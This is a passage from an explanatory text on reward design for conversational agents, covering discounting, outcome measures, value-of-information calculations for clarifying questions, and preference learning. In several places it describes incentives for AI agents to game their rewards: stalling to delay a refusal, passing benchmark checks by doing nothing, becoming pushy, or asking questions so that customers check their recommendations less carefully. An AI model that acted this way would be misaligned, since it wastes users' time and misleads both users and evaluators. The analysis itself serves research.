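| 1 or −1, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.729 | −0.729 | −0.387 |
| 1 or 0, cost of 0.05 per utterance | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

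When failure is penalized and future rewards are discounted, a late failure is better for the agent than an early one, so an agent that expects a refusal gains by delaying it. In a sales conversation, this wastes the customer's time. The same incentive is useful in the textbook's example of a cart balancing a pole, where the designer wants the pole to stay up as long as possible. The only reward is −1 when the pole falls, and the discount makes it best to delay the fall.

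A penalty for each turn can make an agent give up early. If a sale would take six more utterances, each with a penalty of 0.05, and has a 25% chance of success, continuing is worth $0.25 - 0.30 = -0.05$, so the agent should end the conversation. That may be the right decision if 0.05 fairly estimates the burden of a turn on the customer and the company, but designers often pick such numbers by intuition.

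### Conversations that end without an answer

A customer may leave without deciding, or the conversation may reach its length limit. The designer has to assign a reward to these endings too, and its size relative to the reward for a refusal is what matters.

Suppose the agent's reward is +1 for an acceptance, −1 for a refusal, and 0 for running out of turns. Making an offer with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the agent would do better to chat until time runs out. The same holds whenever the chance is below 50%. Zhang and colleagues remove this incentive to stall by making every call end as an acceptance or a refusal, even though the simulated user can hang up and a call can last at most 20 turns. The incentive would have mattered in their merchant calls, where acceptance rates ranged from 20% to 51%, depending on the model.

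In Jiang and colleagues' negotiations, walking away earns zero. If the untrained agent almost always walks away, nearly all its rewards are zero and it has almost nothing to learn from. In that case, Jiang and colleagues suggest better prompting or some initial training on examples.

Leaving isn't always a failure, since someone who got a useful answer on the second turn may close the window. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which is about rewards for coding agents, uses a language model to label each whole session as a success, a partial success, a failure or abandoned. The "abandoned" label keeps ambiguous cases separate from the rest, but a designer who trains on it must still choose a numerical reward for them.

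A turn limit also changes the values of states, because an offer on the last turn can't have a follow-up. The transcript shows how many turns have passed, but the agent also needs to know the limit. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, scoring unfinished conversations as failures will make slow but promising approaches look worse than they are.

### Ways to measure the outcome

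**System records.** The cheapest evidence is often in the software the agent uses. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer-service agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct database for that task. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts. The reward is a product of two scores, each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

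In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can make only the return or the exchange. The agent succeeds if it files exactly the right return and its messages contain two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The wording and order of the conversation make no difference.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the full reward even if it broke the shop's rules by filing the return without the customer's confirmation. The check is weakest when the agent should change nothing, for example because a ticket is non-refundable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a single check of the final state also ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

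Exact matching also works only for tasks with one right result, and real customers are often happy with any of several flights. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Researchers still use such checks because they are fast and objective. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies this kind of check to agents that build a form for the user to fill in. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a later version of the test that also reports whether the agent conveyed the necessary information and what share of the expected actions it carried out. A reward that included that share would no longer depend only on the outcome.

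Zhang and colleagues set the reward to +1 or −1 based on what the merchant or courier decided during the call. The reward is the same whether a merchant cancels the next day or benefits for years.

The outcome of a negotiation can be more detailed than yes or no. When Jiang and colleagues' agent sells an item, its reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, so it must weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the sale. If an item is listed at \$100, asking for \$95 with a 60% chance of agreement gives an expected reward of 0.57, and asking for \$80 with a 90% chance gives 0.72. Under this formula, even a sale at \$10 beats no sale, although most owners would rather keep a \$100 item than sell it for \$10.

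All six scores measure only the agent's own gain. In one task, two sides divide books, hats and balls, which each side values differently, and the agent's reward is its points divided by five. An agent that gets six points receives a reward of 1.2, whether the other side gets nine points or one.

**Ratings.** Asking people how a conversation went captures information that no database contains. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) uses a collection of conversations between strangers who were told to talk for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a long survey. Of the 1,636 conversations with a usable score, 1,510 fell in the middle of three bands, 91 in the top and 35 in the bottom, so clear successes and failures were rare. The researchers also note that collecting such reports for every dialogue isn't feasible. Ratings can also be wrong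 about the outcome, since a customer can give a pleasant agent top marks before finding out that it booked the wrong date.

**A model as judge.** A language model can read every transcript, including those whose users never filled in a survey. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses one to score whole dialogues on correctness (30% of the total), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%). A dialogue with half marks for efficiency and adaptability and full marks for the rest gets 0.85. Another dialogue with the same correct answer might get 1, so this score is given at the end but does not depend only on the outcome. *ToolTurns* also includes a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent met the user's need.

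*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a narrower judgement for its final reward. The judge model has the hidden correct answer and classifies the agent's last turn as correct, wrong or still asking, though the training also rewards earlier turns. Even a judge that is given the whole conversation may score only part of it. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), the judge's instructions include the full history, but the judge is asked only about the last response.

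It is doubtful that such scores track success. Züfle and colleagues tested four open models with up to about 30 billion parameters as judges, and the highest correlation between a model's scores and the strangers' own ratings was 0.32. They also collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight, either with one of four AI systems or with a human agent, and asked raters which of two calls had completed the task better. Choosing the shorter call matched the raters 65% of the time, and no judge model did better. Human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time. Stronger models might do better, but a designer should check a judge's scores against human ratings before training on them.

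Style scores can also rise while results get worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of their training that used the final decision and the user's changing willingness, the agent's proactivity rating from three judge models rose from 3.11 to 3.23 out of 5, but its acceptance rate fell from 46% to 39%. The researchers concluded that the agent had become too pushy.

**Comparing two conversations.** People or models can also pick the better of two whole conversations, which avoids having to agree on a scale. The choice doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether either conversation succeeded. Jiang and colleagues think such comparisons are often impractical to collect for long conversations. Two of the four models that Züfle and colleagues tested picked the first conversation about 90% of the time. The best model was right in 91% of comparisons between the top and bottom bands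 but only 65% of more typical ones, where always choosing the longer conversation would have been right 61% of the time.

Longer conversations were better for strangers getting to know each other, while shorter ones were better for booking flights. A fixed penalty for each turn that suits one kind of conversation could therefore be quite wrong for another.

### NJFun: an early test with real callers

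NJFun, the telephone guide to New Jersey, shows how several of these measures behave when only one is the reward. Singh and colleagues gave each caller tasks such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The final reward was +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise. Every earlier step had a reward of zero. They did not discount rewards, because reasonable values of $\gamma$ did not change the learned policy.

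The measure was strict. In one call, the recogniser picked up the town's name once, but the system never stored it as the location, so it searched the whole state and found 11 historic sites. The caller rated the call "bad". The reward was −1, and it would have been −1 even if the right site had been first on the list.

For training, the system chose at random whenever it had two options. The 54 training callers, all AT&T employees, produced 311 complete dialogues. From these the researchers estimated how callers responded and computed the policy with the highest expected reward. Under this policy, the system opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if it had to ask again, and usually asked callers to confirm their answers only when the recogniser's confidence was low. Then 21 new callers held 124 dialogues with the system while it followed this fixed policy.

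| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Caller's rating: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "It was easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. For completed tasks it is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the partial-credit result points the same way, so the improvement is probably real. The baseline was weak, though, because no designer would ship a system that chooses at random. Singh and colleagues also used the training dialogues to compare the learned policy with five standard fixed ones. It did better than four of them, with p-values at or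 near the usual threshold, but not significantly better than the fifth, which always asked open questions and always confirmed.

The gain was also smaller than estimated from the training data. The learned policy's estimated average reward was 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but its average with new callers was 0.274, or 64%. Some shortfall is normal, because an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate out of trillions will tend to pick one whose estimate was raised partly by luck.

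None of the callers' ratings changed significantly. Fewer callers rated the learned policy very high or very low, and the researchers had no firm explanation for this. With 21 test callers, the study could have missed a modest change in satisfaction, but it found no evidence that completing more tasks made people like the system more.

The average also combines different results from callers' early and later tasks. On the first two tasks, completion went from 66% under random choices to 55% under the learned policy, a drop that was not statistically significant. On the last four, it rose from 46% to 69%, which was highly significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people who already knew the system, since most of the training dialogues came from callers who had used it at least twice. An open question like "How may I help you?" is plausibly harder for someone who doesn't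 know what the system can do. But callers did the six tasks in the same order, starting with a museum in Morristown and an evening cruise from Cape May, so the difference might instead come from the tasks themselves.

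## Why a question asked now can pay off later

A question brings no immediate reward, so it is worth asking only if the reply improves a later choice enough to justify the extra turn.

### One question before one recommendation

Suppose a travel agent knows that 60% of customers like this one want the beach and 40% want the mountains. The agent can recommend only one trip. The customer accepts if it is the kind they want and leaves otherwise, so recommending the beach right away succeeds 60% of the time.

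The agent could instead start by asking which they prefer. People sometimes answer carelessly or misunderstand, so suppose the reply is correct 90% of the time. Out of 100 customers, 54 want the beach and say so, while 4 want the mountains but say "beach". If the reply is "beach", the agent's belief that the customer wants the beach therefore rises from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.931.$$

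If the reply is "mountains", the belief falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.143.$$

The agent should recommend whichever destination the customer names. This is the right choice for the 54 customers who correctly said "beach" and the 36 who correctly said "mountains", so asking the question raises the success rate from 60% to 90%.

Asking a question first delays the success by one turn. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, asking is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and recommending at once is worth 0.6, so the agent should ask. A myopic agent, with $\gamma = 0$, values the question at zero and recommends the beach.

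If the designer subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ for the question and doesn't discount, asking is worth $0.9 - c$, which beats the 0.6 from not asking as long as $c$ is below 0.3. If there is only a discount factor $\gamma$, asking is worth $0.9\gamma$, which beats 0.6 when $\gamma$ is above $2/3$. With both a penalty and a discount factor of 0.9, asking is better as long as $c$ is below 0.21.

The reply also has to be reliable enough to change the agent's recommendation. If replies were correct only 55% of the time, a customer who said "mountains" would still have a 55% chance of wanting the beach. The agent would recommend the beach whatever the customer said, and the question would waste a turn. The same thing happens if the agent is already confident. If 95% of customers want the beach and replies are 90% reliable, a customer who says "mountains" still has a 68% chance of wanting the beach.

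All of this assumes that a wrong recommendation ends the conversation. If the customer stays and gives the agent another try, a recommendation works as a question too, because a refusal shows what the customer doesn't want. With only two kinds of trip, it shows exactly what they do want. Recommending the beach and then, if necessary, the mountains is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.96$ when nobody leaves. Asking first is worth only 0.89, even with a second recommendation for the customers who answered incorrectly. The best choice depends on how many customers leave after a bad recommendation:

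| Customers who leave after a wrong recommendation | Value of recommending at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Guessing gets much worse when there are more options, because each refusal rules out only one. Suppose there are 18 equally popular activities in six groups of three, and the customer never leaves. Recommending the activities one at a time is worth 0.47. Asking which group the customer prefers and then recommending the activities in that group one at a time is worth 0.81, if the customer answers accurately.

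### The value of a question in general

The same calculation works for any question. Let $b(z)$ be the agent's belief that the hidden facts about the customer are $z$, and let $U(z,d)$ be the reward for making the final decision $d$ when they are. The value of deciding now is

$$V_0(b) = \max_d \sum_z b(z)\,U(z,d).$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and the reply is $x$, its belief changes to $b_x$. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the decision:

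$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_x P(x \mid q, b)\,V_0(b_x) - V_0(b).$$

In the beach example this is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, which is why 0.3 was the most the question could cost. With a discount as well as a cost, the agent should ask if

$$\gamma \sum_x P(x \mid q, b)\,V_0(b_x) - c > V_0(b).$$

Before discounting and any penalty for asking, the value of information can't be negative, because the agent is free to ignore the reply. It is zero if the same decision is best after every possible reply. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that a medical test has no value if the doctor would choose the same treatment whatever the result.

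A fact can matter a great deal to the outcome and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy factory whose records contain outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit the factory can make but doesn't change the best recipe, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, so asking about it is useful.

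Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule on two guessing games, in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Suppose a question deducts 0.05 points and raises the chance of a correct guess by two percentage points. The expected gain is 0.2 points in the medical game and 0.02 in the animal game, so the question is worth asking only in the medical game. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% sure" does not account for this difference.

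Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate each part of the formula. The model outputs its beliefs, predicts how the user might reply to a multiple-choice or yes-no question, and updates its beliefs for each possible reply. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each setting.

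The exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96 on the guessing games, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do no worse on average than asking nothing, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals.

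The same reasoning applies to getting information without asking a person. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a model that can search before it answers. The reward for a correct answer is 1, or $\gamma$ if the model searched first. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a model that is 95% sure should answer at once, because even if a search guaranteed a correct answer, the reward would be only 0.9.

### Why looking one question ahead can fail

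The formula for $\text{VoI}(q)$ assumes that the agent will decide as soon as it gets the reply, which can make a useful question look worthless.

Suppose two friends are travelling together, and each is equally likely to prefer the sea or the mountains. The agent must book one shared tour if they agree and two separate tours if they differ. If it books now, it has a 50% chance of being right. Asking only one friend doesn't improve that chance, because the other is still equally likely to agree or disagree, but asking both makes success certain.

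| Plan | Chance of success | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Book now | 50% | 0.50 |
| Ask one friend, then book | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ask both, one at a time, then book | 100% | 0.81 |

An agent that looks only one question ahead books at once, because booking now is worth 0.50 and asking one friend before booking is worth 0.45. Working backwards with the Bellman equation avoids this mistake. After one friend has replied, booking is worth 0.5 and asking the other friend is worth 0.9, so the value of that state is 0.9. Asking the first friend is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The one-question formula values that state at only 0.5 because it leaves out the option of asking again.

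Real tasks contain facts like this. In a ride-planning task from Tang and colleagues, the operator knows that each ride is limited to 25 minutes, but the records don't include this limit. They measure a fact's importance by how badly the safest plan can do if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ride limit scores 0 for a planner who knows only the records, but 0.141 for one who knows all the other missing facts. One vehicle's early return time instead drops from 0.353 to 0.007 once the planner knows the other missing facts. The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent already knows and what else it will ask.

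Checking every possible series of questions isn't practical, because the number of series grows exponentially with their length. Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that choosing the best set of observations can be extremely hard even in models where updating a belief is easy. They also found efficient exact methods for simpler cases, such as a chain of temperature readings over time.

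Heckerman and colleagues proposed a shortcut for choosing medical tests. If no test is worth its cost alone, their method ranks the tests and calculates the value of doing the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the doctor does the top-ranked test and the method repeats the calculation with the result. In the example of the two friends, the pair of questions would be worthwhile, so the method would select the first one. Heckerman and colleagues also cite a 1968 study of a heart-disease program in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. That simpler rule may be good enough when most tests are useful by themselves.

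A conversational agent can also put both questions in one message. If both friends answer, it needs only one extra turn and gets a value of 0.9. Free text has this advantage over a menu of single questions, although a customer who gets ten questions at once may answer only a few or give up.

An agent trained by trial and error can learn that the first question is valuable without calculating this in advance, if it sometimes asks both questions and then books the right tour. But if it always books after one reply, it will succeed only 50% of the time and learn not to ask.

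### Williams's ticket-booking task

Williams's small telephone task, with three cities and six possible trips, shows how a system can decide when to stop asking. The system gets +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for printing the wrong one and −1 for each question. If it has probability $p$ of choosing the right ticket, printing is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Without discounting, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of the right ticket by more than 0.05 on average, since $20 \times 0.05 = 1$. If all six trips are equally likely at the start of the call, printing a ticket immediately is worth −6.67. At 80% confidence, printing is worth 6, and a question that raises the chance to 90% brings the total to $8 - 1 = 7$. At 95% confidence, the system should print, because printing is worth 9 and asking first can bring the total to at most $10 - 1 = 9$.

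A myopic system would also ask questions in this task, but only to put off a likely penalty. It would compare the immediate reward for a question, −1, with the expected reward for printing, and would print as soon as $p$ passed 0.45. It could therefore print a ticket that was more likely to be wrong than right. Some dialogue systems do choose the action with the best immediate score. Williams notes that their designers have to design the scores to reward progress towards the goal, which can take more trial and error.

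In this task, the POMDP's lead over an MDP policy trained on the same rewards grew as speech-recognition errors became more common. The POMDP had a similar advantage over three strategies written by hand.

The POMDP probably outperformed the MDP because it could work out whether another question was worth losing a point, while a system with a single guess has no measure of how much doubt remains. The comparison favoured the POMDP, however, because the simulated callers behaved according to the same probabilities it had used for planning. A real system has to estimate those probabilities and will get some wrong.

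### Learning to ask from imagined conversations

In 2023, Hong and colleagues built a travel agent that learned to ask questions by training on conversations GPT-3.5 had made up. To vary the conversations, GPT-3.5 first described different kinds of customer, then wrote some conversations in which the agent succeeded and some in which it failed. It then rewrote the conversations so that customers didn't reveal their preferences too early, because asking questions would otherwise have gained the agent little.

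GPT-2, a small model, learned from these conversations using offline Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from stored data. In the travel task, it had to find out which of 18 activities a customer would enjoy. In a teaching task, it had to explain an idea from reinforcement learning at the right level, so it needed to find out what the learner already knew.

Twelve people talked to the trained GPT-2 and to GPT-3.5, whose instructions told it to gather information. They rated both from 1 to 5.

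| Average rating | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Natural conversation | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Asked useful questions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5 followed the instruction to ask questions, but it tended to ask many in one message. The trained model asked one short question at a time and used the reply to choose the next. In the simulated travel conversations, its messages averaged 43 tokens, compared with 118 for GPT-3.5.

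In those simulations, the trained model was far ahead of GPT-3.5 on first recommendations (44% against 18%) but only slightly ahead by the end (86% against 82%). With 50 customers, the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final gap is only two customers, which is practically a tie. GPT-3.5 was also at a disadvantage on first recommendations because it often suggested several activities at once and only the first one counted.

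The near tie makes sense if wrong guesses do little harm. GPT-3.5 also played the customers, each of whom had one specific activity in mind, and Hong and colleagues found that these simulated customers described their tastes more directly than real people do. They also gave the agent several tries, whereas a real customer might have lost patience after two bad suggestions.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 to imitate the imagined conversations, either all of them or only the successful ones. They then wrote openings in which a customer was confused or unhappy, let each version continue, and had the same 12 people rate the results. In the travel task, satisfaction was 3.4 for reinforcement learning, 1.9 for imitating all the conversations and 1.5 for imitating only the successful ones. But the ratings for asking useful questions were almost the same, at 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2. Reinforcement learning's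 advantage seems to have come from responding better to complaints, for instance by offering something cheaper. The researchers used only three openings per task, and chose them because they expected imitation to do badly.

The study is good evidence that a small model can learn from a final reward to ask short, well-timed questions, but it provides little evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5.

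### What current models ask

Recent studies suggest that models still ask too few questions, and often ask about the wrong things. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models typically answered ambiguous factual questions more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of cases.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or booking a stay. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each request in their own words and often left something out. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% of these were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than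 half were about something the user had already said.

The candy factory and the ride-planning task come from Ask2Decide, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to measure whether models ask about the right things. A model plans delivery routes or nurses' shifts, for example, while a simulated operator knows facts missing from the records. Many of the facts that change the best plan have a similar-sounding counterpart that doesn't. It may matter that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00, for instance, while the return time of another makes no difference.

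Three of the four models tested regularly asked questions. Before submitting a plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the counterparts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall. On a scale where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is an impossible one, its first plans averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. So it was very good at planning but poor at finding the facts it needed. On a set of 17 larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

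Asking more often doesn't reliably help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 office tasks and succeeded in 3% of them, while Claude asked far less and succeeded in 11%. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as the number of questions grew, success on software tasks levelled off and the share of questions that users could answer fell.

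Li, Cao and colleagues ran a better test by requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, with everything else unchanged. On the simulated users' requests, it met 42.1% of requirements with the rule and 43.4% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about a quarter of the questions in the main experiment concerned missing information, so requiring more questions was unlikely to help much without the skill of working out which missing fact could change the decision.

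### Using the reply

Asking a good question doesn't help if the agent misuses the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, studied this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions about company accounts. In a typical ambiguous case, the user asks for net sales without giving the year. Before training, the models asked for clarification on less than 1% and about 5% of the ambiguous questions. After training on example conversations, they did so on 68% and 71%.

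The answers improved much less. When the trained models asked for clarification, their final answers were right only 28% of the time for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Su and Healey conclude that answering well after clarification remains the bottleneck.

The figures don't fully separate asking from answering, though. Any clarifying question counted as the right decision, even one about the wrong thing, to which the simulated user replied only "irrelevant". So some of the failures came from bad questions. The models also got only 38% and 36% of the unambiguous questions right, so they had trouble with the accounts in general. They were small models by 2026 standards and worked in a single domain.

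PersonaCUABench offers some support from stronger models. On information tasks, agents that asked about a requirement the user had left out then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. When the same requirements were in the original request, agents met them 61% of the time. On tasks that required an action, such as sending a message, agents that asked met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases. The samples are small, but the results suggest that models can have difficulty using information they receive mid-task.

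The formula assumes that the agent makes the best decision after every reply, so asking is worth less to an agent that doesn't. Suppose the customer names one kind of trip and the travel agent sometimes recommends the other by mistake. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent must recommend what the customer named at least 71% of the time for asking to beat an immediate recommendation of the beach. An agent that uses replies badly early in training may therefore learn to stop asking, even though asking would be worthwhile once it had learned to use them. Methods that reward a question for its later effects have the same problem.

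### When asking is a mistake

Asking can do harm when the request is already complete. When Li, Cao and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question before carrying out the benchmark's original, fully specified action tasks, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few tasks, but the cause is clear enough, because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't in the original task. In one task from the main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so the task failed. It succeeded when the agent didn't ask.

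This is partly a flaw in the simulation, since a real person who adds a constraint may mean it. But real people can also answer confidently when they haven't thought about the question, and an agent that treats such an answer as a firm requirement may get a worse result.

An agent also doesn't need to ask when it can show a draft and correct it with little effort. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, and almost all of its first plans were impossible. After up to two rounds of rejection and revision, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. This approach would be reasonable for drafting an itinerary, where the customer can easily point out what is wrong, but poor for booking nonrefundable flights.

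Asking questions may also have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people read responses that contained errors, and the model had asked clarifying questions before half of these responses. People agreed with the faulty paragraph 66% of the time after clarifying questions, compared with 57% otherwise. They also reported the error less often, in 30% of cases compared with 38%. With 180 responses in each group, these differences could partly be chance. If the effect is real, an agent rewarded for acceptance could gain from asking questions even when it ignores the replies, because customers would check its recommendations less carefully.

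## How this differs from training on preferences between single utterances

Chatbots are usually adjusted to human preferences through *per-utterance preference learning*, in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same conversation. This method can use the same language model and many of the same algorithms as training on a final reward, but it maximises something different.

### The two objectives

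Let $s$ be the conversation so far, and let $a$ and $a'$ be two possible responses. The standard method gives each response a score $r(s,a)$ and assumes that the annotator's choice depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. If one response leads by 1, it wins 73% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible, and training then looks for a policy that maximises

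$$J_{\text{utterance}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big],$$

where $D$ is a fixed collection of conversations. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

The sequential objective is the expected final reward over whole conversations that the policy itself helps to produce:

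$$J_{\text{conversation}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_T \sim \pi}\big[r(s_T)\big].$$

| | Per-utterance preferences | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | one response | the finished conversation |
| Where the earlier messages come from | a fixed dataset | the agent's own conversations |
| Effect on later replies | counts only if the annotator anticipates it | counts through the final reward |

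Using long conversations as data doesn't make the training sequential. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), for example, samples several responses to each user message, pairs a better one with a worse one, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The earlier conversation serves only as a prompt. According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn comparisons or of conversations that differ only in the last response.

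The two objectives can rank the same utterances differently. Suppose the customers in the earlier beach example compare a beach recommendation with a question about which trip they prefer. The 60% who want the beach pick the recommendation because it is right for them, and the 40% who want the mountains pick the question. The reward model then scores the recommendation higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and training favours it. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the question is worth 0.81 and the recommendation 0.6.

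These customers judged their own interests correctly. Most of them were slightly better off without the question, but the rest would have lost the whole trip without it. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much difference it makes to them, so a small gain for the majority can outweigh a large loss for the minority.

The fixed dataset also leaves the model unprepared for its own mistakes. If the agent in the stored conversations always asks about the budget early on, a model trained on them gets no practice at recovering when it has forgotten to ask, as it will have to with real customers. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch between training and use *covariate shift*. It remains even when training samples new responses from the current model, because the messages before those responses still come from the stored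 conversations.

### When better utterances make a better conversation

If a conversation has only one response, the two objectives are the same. They can also agree for longer conversations if the score of an utterance is its Q-value, the expected final reward when the agent says it and then continues with its current policy.

Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi'$ a new one. Suppose that in every state the new policy's choices are at least as good on average, judged by the old policy's Q-values:

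$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s).$$

Then, by the *policy improvement theorem*, the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations, so $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$ in every state.

To see why, suppose the agent uses the new policy for its first utterance and the old one after that. The condition guarantees that this is at least as good as using the old policy throughout. Now suppose it uses the new policy for its first two utterances. The first leads to the same states as before, and in each of them the new policy's choice is again at least as good on average. Repeating this step until the end of the conversation replaces the old policy completely without ever lowering the expected reward.

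The total gain is the sum of the gains from the separate utterances:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)\big] - V^{\pi}(s_t)\Big)\right].$$

An algorithm that improves one response at a time can improve whole conversations, because a response's Q-value already accounts for the later turns. The scores don't have to equal the Q-values, since adding the same amount to every response's score in a given state leaves the ranking unchanged. A judge only needs to know the differences in Q-value between those responses.

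In practice, the Q-values are estimates. Jiang and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, a policy that picks the utterance with the highest estimate can be worse than the old policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of up to 0.02, the worst case is a loss of 0.4. Actual losses should usually be much smaller, but small errors can add up over a conversation. The estimates also have to be accurate in the states that the new policy reaches, which may be rare in the old policy's data.

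Human raters seldom know these Q-values. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use the example of a chatbot that could either answer a user or ask for more details. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next. An experienced travel agent might predict the customer's reply, but the Q-value also depends on how well the model would use that reply. Su and Healey's small models usually gave a wrong final answer even after asking for clarification, so a rater who expected a competent follow-up would have overrated the models' questions. Q-values also change as the model improves, so old ratings can become outdated.

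### Learning the scores from finished conversations

Developers can instead estimate Q-values from what happened in past conversations. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, or IterPO, Jiang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations with their final rewards.
2. Label each utterance with the discounted reward that followed it.
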